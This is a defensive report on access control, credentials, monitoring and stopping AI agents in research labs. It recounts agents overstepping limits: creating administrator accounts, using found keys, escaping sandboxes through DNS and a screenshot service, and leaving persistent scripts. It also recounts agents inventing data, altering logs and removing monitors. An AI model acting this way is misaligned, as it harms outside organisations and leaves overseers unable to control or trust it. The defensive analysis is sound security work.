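An agent should never approve its own access request. Who may approve it should depend on the access requested. The researcher who started the task can approve access that she holds herself. Requests for anything beyond that should go to the owner of the system or data, who knows what depends on it. For administrator rights, or access by an agent whose safeguards are off, it seems reasonable to require approval from both the system's owner and someone outside the research team.

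Whoever approves an agent's access should expect to answer for it. In 1Password's survey, respondents disagreed about who is responsible in practice for an agent's actions, and 65 per cent thought it should be someone other than the person who is responsible now. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a 1Password executive, Jason Meller, who places responsibility with the person who authorised the access, regardless of who wrote the agent's instructions. The rule is useful because it gives approvers a reason to read what they sign, but it would be unfair if the organisation had not shown them the agent's effective access.

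Granting access per task does not help much when the task is very long. A training run may last for weeks, and a credential that lasts as long as the run is hardly different from a standing one. Such runs need shorter grants, which the policy service renews only while the agent still needs them. Any dataset the agent copied or account it created during the task also remains after its credential expires or is revoked. A series of small grants, each reasonable, can also add up to a dangerous combination like the one in EchoLeak.

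Someone still has to review the limits in the policy service, because a careless rule there would apply to every agent that uses it. But there are far fewer rules than accounts, and each rule can have a named owner who understands what it allows.

### Rubber stamps and automatic removal

More frequent reviews could make things worse. Suppose a laboratory has 200 agent accounts with 30 permissions each. A reviewer would have 6,000 permissions to check, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten seconds each. Few people could do that every month and still think about each one. Most would start approving whole pages without reading them, and the laboratory's signed records would wrongly show that every permission had been checked. Those records are worse than none if they persuade managers that the access is safe.

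The answer is to do less of the review by hand. Software can remove any permission that an agent has not used for, say, 30 days, without asking anyone. In the ordinary review a permission stays unless somebody finds a reason to remove it, whereas here it goes unless somebody gives a reason to keep it. If the other accounts resemble the charting agent's, this would cut the 6,000 lines to 1,400. Software could then approve the routine ones against the owner's limits and send people only the exceptions:

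- unused permissions that an owner wants to keep;
- any route to administrator rights or to a secrets store;
- any route to the internet or another organisation's systems;
- access for an agent whose safeguards are off.

PCI DSS would still require management to acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate, which a manager can do more honestly with a list of 40 exceptions than with one of 6,000 lines.

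Automatically removing unused permissions will sometimes break things. In 1Password's survey, 38 per cent of respondents said their company had suffered outages, disruptions or delays from credential problems, such as expired or revoked credentials. An agent that prepares a quarterly report may need a permission it hasn't used for two months. It is safer for the software to warn the owner and suspend the permission for a few weeks before deleting it, with a quick way to restore it in the meantime. If restoring access takes days, researchers will ask for broad permissions at the start and find ways to keep them active.

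A harder problem is that an agent may use a permission its task doesn't require, simply because it found it. Agents at OpenAI constantly used their access to the package store, partly to run a message board. A rule that removes only unused permissions would have left that access in place. People therefore also need to sample the permissions in regular use and compare what the agent did with them to the purpose its owner recorded.

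The laboratory can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a plainly inappropriate permission to a review list, without granting it, and seeing whether anyone marks it for removal. If reviewers keep approving it, the laboratory should shorten the list before considering more frequent reviews.

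## Credential hygiene when the holder is an AI agent

An access review determines which permissions an agent keeps, but the agent needs credentials to use them. Credential hygiene usually means the rules on where an organisation stores its credentials, how long they last and how it cancels them. Security staff wrote most of these rules to stop thieves, and several do nothing to prevent an agent from causing harm with a credential that nobody has stolen.

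### Theft and misuse

In March 2026, an attacker stole a credential from METR. One of METR's researchers was running agents on a personal cloud computer, through a web application that an AI model had written. A fault in the application silently disabled its sign-in check and left it open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the application and asked one of the agents for its model-provider key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

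Misuse means that the agent itself does the damage, with a credential it was given or one it found. In the OpenAI incident, agents misused both the shared package-store credential they had been given and the Hugging Face tokens they found online.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher's agent left its test environment during a hacking benchmark and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers. To WorkOS, the researcher's misbehaving agent was an outside attacker.

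Most guidance recommends some mixture of six measures:

- a vault, which keeps credentials encrypted and releases them only to approved programs;
- rotation, which replaces a credential with a new one and cancels the old one;
- a short life, after which the credential expires without anyone having to act;
- narrow scope, which is least privilege applied to a single credential;
- binding, which makes a credential work only on the machine that holds a matching private key;
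- fast revocation, which cancels a credential before it would have expired.

| Measure | A thief uses the credential elsewhere | An agent misuses its own credential | An agent uses a credential it has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Leaves fewer copies to steal | No effect, because the vault gives it to the agent | Leaves fewer copies to find, unless the agent can open the vault |
| Rotation | Ends access at the next change | No effect, because the agent receives the replacement | Makes old copies useless |
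| Short life | Ends access within minutes, unless the thief can renew | No effect while the agent can renew | Makes most copies useless before the agent finds them |
| Narrow scope | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Binding | Blocks use on any other machine | No effect | Blocks use, unless the credential belongs to the same machine |
| Fast revocation | Ends access once somebody notices | Ends access once somebody notices | Ends access once somebody works out which credential it was |

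Four of the six measures do nothing about an agent that misuses its own credential. Narrow scope is the only measure that helps in every case without anyone first noticing a problem, so it deserves the most effort when the holder is an agent.

In the METR theft, the stolen key worked only for models that anyone can buy access to, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their safeguards, but the researcher had no access to those. However, the key's scope did not limit how much the attacker could use it, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on keys of this kind.

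### Credentials within an agent's reach

An agent can often find credentials on the machine it runs on. Microsoft (2026) warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, inherits whatever identities its machine can use, and advises running it only in an isolated environment that contains no credentials except those meant for the agent.

Machines used for software development contain many credentials. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software collected secrets from such machines, and GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed what it took. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines and says at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and tool caches, so putting the original in a vault would not have removed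 the other copies.

GitGuardian has also tested whether an agent would look for secrets without being told to. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave it to an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated hacking. Some prompts asked the agent only to assess the repository's security. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by GitGuardian, reports that the agent began looking for secrets within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated. The model declined to use any of them.

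An agent in a hacking framework has an obvious reason to look for passwords, so the test is weak evidence about agents that draw charts or answer email. But it does show that an agent can look for passwords without a specialized tool. This version of ARTEX had no secrets scanner, and the agent used commands that programmers use every day.

### Secrets in public code

Programmers sometimes paste a key into their code to get it working and later publish the code without removing the key. GitGuardian scans the changes that people publish on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It found 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024.

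The rise is less alarming than it looks, because the number of published changes grew by almost 43 per cent and secrets per change fell slightly. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, so part of the increase may come from better detection, although some of the new detectors only label more exactly secrets that the company would have counted anyway. The total also includes secrets that no longer worked or never did.

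GitGuardian retested leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64 per cent of them still worked in January 2026. Some owners may have deleted the secret from their code and thought that was enough. But Git, the software that stores the code, keeps every earlier version, so anyone who looks can still find the secret and use it until the owner revokes it.

Coding agents can add to these leaks by accident. According to GitGuardian, 3.2 per cent of the changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped to write in 2025 exposed a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public changes. The monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes and had fallen to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. That peak, 3.1 per cent, is lower than the yearly average, so GitGuardian presumably measured the two differently.

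Attackers now use AI agents to collect leaked credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers' agents searching GitHub for the OAuth secrets that applications use to sign in. In one case, an agent found such a secret and signed in to an organisation's Microsoft cloud as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault. Some of its first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's API, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one.

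Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from a single case and is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that Microsoft attributes this case to agent software in general, whereas some other reports name ARTEX. The five minutes run from the start of the search, so the secret may have been public for years. But the case was part of a larger campaign. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October a single IP address used leaked but still valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations' tenants.

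The organisation in the five-minute case had put its secrets in a vault, as the guidance recommends. The vault did not protect them because the leaked secret belonged to an application that was allowed to open it. Credentials that unlock a vault therefore need a narrower scope and a shorter life than any others.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a company replaces a key every 90 days, and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any point during those 90 days. On average, the stolen key will work for half that time, or 45 days. By the same reasoning, a stolen token that lasts 15 minutes will work for an average of 7.5 minutes, so the shorter life cuts the thief's average time by a factor of 8,640.

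The average does not show how much a fast thief can do. If a credential lasts for time T, the chance that it still works at time d after the theft is 1 − d/T, as long as d is less than T. For a 15-minute token and a thief who needs five minutes, the chance is 1 − 5/15, or about 67 per cent. An attacker as fast as the agent in Microsoft's case would therefore succeed about two times in three if it stole the token from a running system. A token that a programmer had published in code a week earlier would already have expired.

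Rotating keys every 90 days offers much less protection. METR's attacker used the stolen key for 21 days. If METR had replaced such keys every 90 days, there was still about a 77 per cent chance that the key would have worked for all 21 days.

All of these figures assume that the theft happens at a random moment and that the company keeps to its rotation schedule, but neither is certain. A key is probably easiest to steal just after it is issued, while people are copying it into new places, and the thief then gets nearly the full 90 days. If nobody rotates the key, the half-lifetime estimate doesn't apply, and the key works until somebody revokes it.

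### When the agent can renew

An agent that uses 15-minute tokens needs a way to get new ones, or its work would stop every 15 minutes. Over a ten-day training run, it would go through 960 tokens. Anyone who stole one would have access for a few minutes, but the agent itself has access for all ten days, as it would with a single ten-day key. If it starts to misuse that access on the second day, the token's expiry won't stop it because it will receive another.

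Each renewal gives the organisation a chance to refuse, as with the renewable grants described earlier. Once the token server stops renewing the agent's token, its access ends within 15 minutes. The short token life therefore limits how long a decision to end access takes to come into force, but a person or an automated system still has to make that decision.

A thief who controls the agent's machine can also renew its token. METR's attacker installed an SSH key, a credential for signing in to a computer remotely, to be able to return. Spread evenly over three weeks, $600,000 of credits comes to about $20 a minute. A thief with a single 15-minute token, stolen on average halfway through its life, would have used about $150 of credits. But this attacker could presumably have returned for a new token every 15 minutes, and the total might have been much the same. Binding the token to the machine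 would not have helped either, because the attacker could have used it from that machine.

### Brokers

If an agent never has the secret, it cannot reveal it. A credential broker is a separate program that makes calls on the agent's behalf. Suppose the charting agent from the earlier example needs to ask an outside model to write a caption:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker and identifies itself with its own workload identity. It has no key for the model provider.
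2. The broker checks which agent is calling and whether its task allows this kind of request.
3. The broker takes the provider's key from a vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the provider.
4. The provider returns the caption to the broker. The broker removes anything that might reveal the key, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, and passes the rest to the agent.
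5. The broker logs the request under the agent's name.

With this arrangement, METR's attacker could not have got the key by asking the agent for it, because the agent would not have had it. The attacker could still have made the agent send requests through the broker, but a broker can count those requests and stop at a daily limit, even if the provider doesn't offer one. METR could also have cut off that agent without changing the key for everyone else.

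Secrets are harder to keep from an agent when they are stored on its machine. Microsoft (2026) found a weakness, since fixed, in a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. The software removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open a system file that listed them, including its Anthropic API key. The agent also reads comments from strangers, so a stranger could have posted one telling it to fetch the key. If a broker holds the secrets on another machine, operators don't need to close every such route.

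A broker gives little protection against an agent that misuses its own permissions. If the agent may delete files, it can ask the broker to delete the wrong ones. The broker can block some misuse if its rules check what each request contains, for example by allowing payments only to known suppliers and below a certain sum. Such rules take time to write and will not cover every case.

The broker also becomes a very attractive target because it can use every key its agents need. Companies that hold keys for many customers have the same problem. Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI systems, found an intrusion into one of its Amazon cloud accounts in May 2026, according to Hacklido, a small security site. Braintrust told customers to replace the model-provider keys they had stored with it.

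If an agent can choose where the broker sends a request, it can obtain the key by naming a server it controls. The broker therefore has to send each key only to addresses approved for that key. Agents at OpenAI exploited a similar weakness when they made the package store send requests all over the internet.

Outside services will see only the broker's credential, which the agents in effect share, so the organisation has to rely on the broker's log to identify the agent. The agents must have no way to alter that log. Running several brokers, each with the keys for one team or one level of sensitivity, would limit what an intruder gains from breaking into any of them and prevent the failure of one broker from stopping every agent.

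Brokers still seem worth the trouble for agents that read text from strangers or run with their safeguards off. An organisation can protect a few brokers much better than thousands of agents that each hold a key. But it has to secure and monitor a broker as a production system, even when every agent that uses it runs in a research environment.

### Why keys stay unchanged

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked more than 500 security professionals how often their organisations rotate the credentials of non-human identities. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, gives two figures that seem to conflict: 92 per cent of organisations fail to rotate these credentials every 90 days, and 59 per cent rotate fewer than half of them that often.

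The 92 and 59 per cent figures are consistent because they use different thresholds. Only 8 per cent of organisations rotate more than three quarters of their credentials every 90 days. The other 92 per cent include the 59 per cent that rotate fewer than half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15 per cent do not know their rate. If these groups do not overlap, the remaining 18 per cent rotate between half and three quarters. The survey therefore does not show that 92 per cent never rotate their credentials, or that they all leave most of them unchanged.

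SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that about 85 per cent of respondents were in the United States and that the largest group worked for organisations with 100 to 1,000 staff. Sponsors paid for the research but had no part in designing it. The answers are estimates by people who may not have counted, and they cover all software accounts, not only those of agents. Rotation is also a poor measure for an organisation that has moved to short-lived tokens, which expire without anyone rotating them.

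Teams leave keys alone mainly because they fear breaking something. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports SANS's finding that teams put availability ahead of credential hygiene because changing a credential can stop a service account from working. The fear is reasonable. Suppose the company in the backup example replaces the backup account's credential and updates the backup program, but years ago somebody also copied the old credential into a monthly invoicing script. The script fails three weeks later, and it takes a day to find out why.

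An operator who leaves the key alone avoids a failure that everyone would notice and accepts a risk of theft that may never materialise. Telling operators to be braver will not change this, so the answer has to be a safer way to rotate. GitGuardian's advice in its sponsored article is to find out which applications depend on a credential before changing it. For a planned rotation, the company can then proceed as follows:

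1. Create a second credential for the same account and leave the first one working.
2. Move each known program to the new credential.
3. Watch the log for further use of the old one. When the invoicing script runs, it appears there by name or address, and somebody updates it.
4. Revoke the old credential once a full business cycle has passed without any use.

This works only if the service allows two credentials at once and logs which of them each program uses. It is also too slow after a theft, because the stolen credential keeps working throughout. In that case the company has to revoke the credential first and repair whatever breaks, which is much easier if an earlier planned rotation has produced a list of the programs that use the credential.

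Rotating credentials often also tends to make each rotation safer. If software changes a credential every night, an overlooked copy causes a failure the next morning, while the person who made it still remembers. A credential that nobody has changed for four years may have dozens of copies, and changing it could break whatever relies on them. Programs that run on a cloud platform can avoid the problem by using workload identities, which leave no stored secret to copy.

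Events can trigger credential rotation as well as access reviews. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* argues for rotating credentials after events such as a new deployment, a change in an agent's permissions or unusual activity, instead of on a schedule. But a key that leaks unnoticed won't trigger rotation, and GitGuardian's retest found many such keys still working after four years. Credentials therefore still need a fixed maximum age as a backstop.

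### Four credentials at Cloudflare

Even a determined effort to rotate credentials can miss some. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, discovered an attack that it traced to a break-in at Okta, its supplier of sign-in software. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported at the time, in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, that a prompt response had contained the attack. The Okta break-in had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and the company meant to rotate them all.

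It missed four credentials because staff wrongly believed they were not in use, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. One was a token that gave remote access to the company's Atlassian systems, which held its internal wiki and bug reports. The other three belonged to service accounts. An intruder first tried the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the break-in, and was reading the wiki and bug reports the next day.

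The list ran to thousands of credentials, so Cloudflare had rotated well over 99 per cent of them. But a thief can try them all and needs only one that works. A 90-day rotation schedule would probably not have protected the company either, because a key stolen at a random moment would have a 70 per cent chance of still working 27 days later, by the formula above.

The belief that the four credentials were unused should have been a reason to revoke them, since revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. The belief was false, and leaving them in place let the intruder in. An organisation that isn't sure whether a credential is in use can disable it and see what stops working, which is unpleasant but less harmful than the intrusion was.

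The harm depended heavily on what each credential could do. One gave access to a separate cloud environment with no route to Cloudflare's main network or to customer data, and the intruder gained little from it. Another had administrator rights over the bug-report system. The intruder used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the original, and later installed remote-control software on the server.

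On 23 November, the intruder added the stolen service account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after the first account was closed, and staff removed the remote-control software about an hour later. The company then rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and physically separated its test and staging systems.

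An agent can leave the same things behind, like the 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI, so revoking its credential isn't enough. The organisation also has to replace every credential the agent could have read, even if the log doesn't show the agent using it, because the agent may have saved a copy. For the charting agent, that means all dozen items in the secrets store. The map of effective access from the last review lists the credentials to replace.

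Revocation may also take longer to work than expected. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has cancelled it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. This delay hardly matters for a 15-minute token, but if a token lasts a year, like the anonymous ones that agents obtained from OpenAI's package store, the organisation may have to replace the signing key, which also cancels everyone else's tokens. It is better to discover this in a drill, by revoking a harmless test credential and timing how long each service takes to refuse it.

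## Monitoring agents, and the authority to stop them

An organisation can revoke a misused credential only after somebody notices the misuse. Noticing it requires records of what each agent did and alerts that pick out the few dangerous actions among many ordinary ones. Whoever receives an alert then needs the authority to stop the agent and a working way to do so.

### What a log entry must contain

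An action is attributable if the records show who took it. For an ordinary service account, the account's name and the time are often enough, but an agent needs a fuller record. Suppose the charting agent from the earlier example reads its team's secrets store one night. The log should contain six items:

| Item | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own workload identity and the researcher it acts for | Shows who acted and on whose authority |
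| Model version | The exact checkpoint | Identifies other runs of the same model |
| Run | The job number, task and safeguards in force | Shows what to stop and what the agent was supposed to be doing |
| Tool call | The full command | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Permission used | Read access to the secrets store | Shows which permission to withdraw |
| Result | Allowed, with the names of the items returned | Shows which credentials to replace |

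The secrets store records which credential was used for a request, and the software running the agent records which command the model wrote. If both also record the same run number, an investigator can match the two entries. Matching them by time alone is nearly impossible when a thousand copies of the agent are working at once.

The service that receives a request should record the result, because the agent's own report of it may be wrong. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an OpenAI model that was looking for revenue data and tried API keys it found exposed on GitHub. One key worked but did not provide the figures, so the model invented them and claimed they came from the site it had been asked to use. OpenAI also found models trying to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the scoring software.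 None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Logs should also record failed attempts. On 6 July 2026, about 12 hours after OpenAI brought its rebuilt package store online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Agents got through about 35 hours later. A log of only successful requests would have omitted this warning.

### Infrastructure logs and monitoring of the model

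Infrastructure logs from sign-in systems, cloud platforms and network equipment record sign-ins, permission changes and connections. They don't depend on the agent's honesty, but they reveal little about its purpose. When agents at OpenAI began leaving notes in the package store in May, each log entry would have looked like a program saving or fetching a file.

Sending a request through another service can hide even more. In July, one OpenAI workload built a long web address containing a small page of code and had an outside screenshot service open it. The code requested data from Hugging Face and displayed the reply, and the workload read the data from the screenshot. A network log might show only a request to the screenshot service and an image coming back.

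Some communication leaves no network record. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, describes an OpenAI experiment in which models on separate virtual machines exchanged invented secrets through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One model changed what the cache held, and the other worked out the message by timing its own requests. OpenAI says it has since added checks for models that try to coordinate.

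Model monitoring covers an agent's tool calls, output and reasoning (the text the model writes for itself as it works). It can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out and show whether the agent opened a file by mistake or had been looking for it.

Session monitoring misses whatever happens outside the monitored session. On 11 July, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a script can keep running after the session that created it ends, and only the infrastructure logs would show what it does.

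A monitor that judges each action separately will miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after a long-running model behaved in ways its tests had not predicted, OpenAI paused internal access to it and added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of steps in a run. But a trajectory covers only one agent, so detecting a message board that agents share requires comparing many runs.

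### Alerts that do not depend on routine

Security software often learns what an account normally does and raises an alert when the account does something else. This suits a backup account that reads one database from one machine at 2 a.m. every night, because a sign-in at noon from another address deserves attention.

An agent might query a database on Monday, install forty software packages on Tuesday and spend Wednesday reading web pages, all for good reasons. Monitoring software that counts only a narrow range of activity as normal will raise alerts all week, and staff will stop reading them. Widening the range to cover everything the agent has done may also let a theft pass as normal. During a hacking evaluation even an attack can look normal, which may be why OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

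Some events are suspicious whatever the agent's task is:

- a new administrator account, or a change of permissions that nobody approved;
- use of a credential that the organisation never issued to that run;
- an attempt, successful or not, to reach an address outside the run's approved list;
- a change to logs, alerts or network rules;
- use of a decoy, such as a fake administrator token that no program needs.

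On 26 June, agents created administrator accounts at OpenAI, including one called "karchive7dee-admin". An alert on every new administrator account would have caught it, even without a record of what the agents normally did.

Checking credentials is just as mechanical. The system that issues credentials keeps a list of those it issued for each run, and software checks every sign-in against it. On 26 May, OpenAI's filtered web service logged an agent writing to Hugging Face with a token that belonged to someone else. A rule against credentials OpenAI had not issued could have raised an alert more than six weeks before the break-in. Inside the organisation, the rule works only if each run has its own identity.

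OpenAI is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires". In a hacking evaluation, these have to be placed outside the exercise, because the agent's task may include stealing any password it finds inside. For the same reason, an alert on new administrator accounts should exclude the machine the agent has been told to attack.

### Three gaps in the response

The time between an agent's harmful act and the moment it is stopped has three parts. The detection gap runs from the act to the alert, the understanding gap lasts until somebody knows what the alert means, and the stopping gap lasts until the agent can no longer act. An organisation needs to measure them separately because each has a different remedy. For example, better detectors can shorten the detection gap, but they don't give a team the ability to switch off a run.

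OpenAI detected an incident quickly on 20 September 2026, but a long delay followed. An internal research model was training in a sandbox that was supposed to offer only stored web pages. According to Diario TI, its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried and failed to contact search engines directly. It then found that the sandbox's DNS service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, forwarded requests to the outside world, and it used this route to question a public chatbot.

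*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

The agent had a way out for roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes, about nine-tenths of it after a person had acknowledged the alert. The acknowledgement was a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, which shows that someone had seen the alert but not that they understood it. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent working out what had happened and how much trying to stop it.

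The direct harm was probably slight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France. But an agent with a more dangerous aim could have done more harm in the same two and a half hours.

Before the run, OpenAI made a safety case, an argument that the work was safe enough to go ahead. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes its two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The second assumption proved correct. But detecting an escape does not end it, so the safety case also needed evidence that an alert would stop the run.

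Detection took much longer in other cases. Mediafax reports that OpenAI took ten days to discover the use of exposed API keys on 15 May. It took 22 days to find that an unreleased model had been adding unrelated instructions to its own working summaries on 18 July, including one to ignore the developer's messages. Anthropic recognised the break-ins by its Claude models only when it reviewed old transcripts, and it missed the one from January for about six months or more.

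The run has usually ended by the time of such a discovery. The developer can still warn the owners of affected systems, replace exposed credentials and restrict the model. Diario TI, citing Reuters, says OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents since July. OpenAI could notify them only because it still had the records.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

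OpenAI has described its partial monitoring before the Hugging Face incident in two slightly different ways. On 18 August it wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, but its technical report says it concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. Under either description, the evaluations behind the July attack were a low priority.

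The new system works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a word or part of a word.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger automated investigators. These read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
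4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
5. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

As well as the training and evaluations mentioned earlier, the rules cover all use of the Astra model with tools since 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

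The two targets allow up to an hour between the system flagging a problem and a pause. An hour would have been a great improvement in July, when the agents' campaign lasted days. But it is too long to stop a theft like the one Microsoft described, in which an agent was copying data from a vault within five minutes. If the 20 September alert counted as critical, staff missed the target for pausing by about two hours.

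OpenAI says the new system would have caught the early activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system in hindsight, when the company knew what to look for. A page alone would also not have been enough, since responders let the run continue after the June alert.

### Who may stop a run

In June, responders saw no sufficient reason to stop, but the new rule for critical alerts would require them to have a reason to carry on. This seems right, because an unnecessary pause usually wastes some computing time and delays work, whereas an attack can harm people outside the company.

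However, the rule gives the duty to three teams, which may disagree. A researcher might recognise a harmless quirk of the task where a security engineer sees an intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders who are paged may end an experiment. OpenAI also promises in the report to clarify who decides about pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart.

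The safest arrangement is probably to let any responder on duty pause a run without asking its owner, and to require security staff to agree before it restarts. The owner should also be able to stop the run, but not to overrule a pause, since the owner has an interest in finishing the experiment. Managers should not penalise someone who pauses a run in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise responders will hesitate, and the written rule will have little effect.

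Pausing an agent is often better than ending its run because it preserves the agent's memory and files for investigators. But the agent's tokens remain valid, and programs it has started elsewhere keep running, so responders also need to revoke its credentials. They may have to stop a group of agents, for example when several have read the same message board. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task.

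For the clearest signals, such as an agent creating an administrator account outside its exercise, software should pause the run before paging anyone. OpenAI says that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The September event shows that an automatic stop can fail, so there should be a second mechanism that does not rely on the first. If the software that manages the job cannot stop it, the identity system can still refuse to renew the job's credentials, and the network can block its connections.

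It also helps if runs stop by default. An outside controller can give each run permission to continue for a few minutes at a time, so that the run pauses if the controller fails or withholds permission. OpenAI is working on a version of this for evaluations, which would end if nobody responded to a page within a short period. Regular drills on harmless runs would show whether the mechanism works and how long it takes to stop a run. OpenAI reviewed its automatic stops before it resumed work on 1 October, according to Diario TI.

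Some American politicians want people outside AI companies to share the power to stop AI systems. Stan describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. In September OpenAI already had the authority to stop its own training run, so a government order would have added little. An executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is more relevant to the actual failure because it directs state officials to check regularly that a kill switch works.

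### Monitoring that belongs to the environment

OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work in October 2026 had switched off or removed monitoring (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*; TechCentral.ie). If each project contains its own monitor, anyone who can edit the project can remove the monitor, including the coding agents that routinely edit it. An agent, like a person, might delete the monitor while simplifying code, without intending to escape oversight.

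The environment should therefore provide the monitoring. The software that launches a job can start the monitor outside the sandbox and withhold the agent's credentials until the monitor is working. The monitor sends its records to a store that neither the agent nor the project can alter. If the records stop arriving while the agent is still active, the launch software treats this as an alarm and pauses the run.

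Projects sometimes have a good reason to change their monitoring, for instance when a faulty test sends hundreds of alerts to the security team. Someone outside the project should approve the change and set a date for normal monitoring to resume. If staff have no way to get changes approved, they will look for ways around the monitoring.

OpenAI is moving partly in this direction. It plans a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity, network activity and the systems that manage its computers. It also plans automated tests of whether the controls still work.

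A central monitor can have flaws. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, according to Diario TI. The outlet also reports that METR and Redwood Research have not verified the fixes. The monitor's credentials need protection as well, because an agent that obtained them might be able to silence the monitor's alerts. An organisation should therefore secure the monitoring system as a production system, even if it monitors only research.

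### False alarms

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, six of 141,006 runs broke into real organisations. Suppose a detector had caught all six and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand. About 4 per cent of its 147 alerts would have been real, and checking the 141 false ones at half an hour each would have taken about 70 hours.

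A second stage improves these figures considerably. If a more careful investigator dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, staff would receive about 13 alerts, nearly half of them real. But the second stage may also dismiss a real case, so staff should regularly read a sample of what it rejects.

A false alarm is more disruptive when it stops more work. Pausing one evaluation among thousands does little harm, but pausing a large training run leaves a great many processors idle, and researchers will soon object if it happens every night. Responders can act on weak evidence more easily if the system lets them isolate a single agent or withdraw a single training task.

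### Researchers' privacy

A full record of an agent's work also reveals a lot about the person using it, and may include their early drafts, private messages and questions they would not ask a colleague. The privacy problem is greatest in internal deployment, where employees connect agents to their daily work. The record of an evaluation that uses invented data may contain almost nothing personal.

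An organisation can make monitoring less intrusive by having software read the records first and letting people see only the sessions it flags. The organisation should log who opens the records and forbid managers from using them to judge performance. Monitoring tools should also remove passwords and keys from the text they store, or the log will become another place where secrets are kept.

Deleting records early protects privacy but makes old events harder to investigate. If Anthropic had deleted all its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found the January incident when it did. One compromise is to keep the log of actions for a long time but delete the surrounding conversation sooner, unless an investigation is open.

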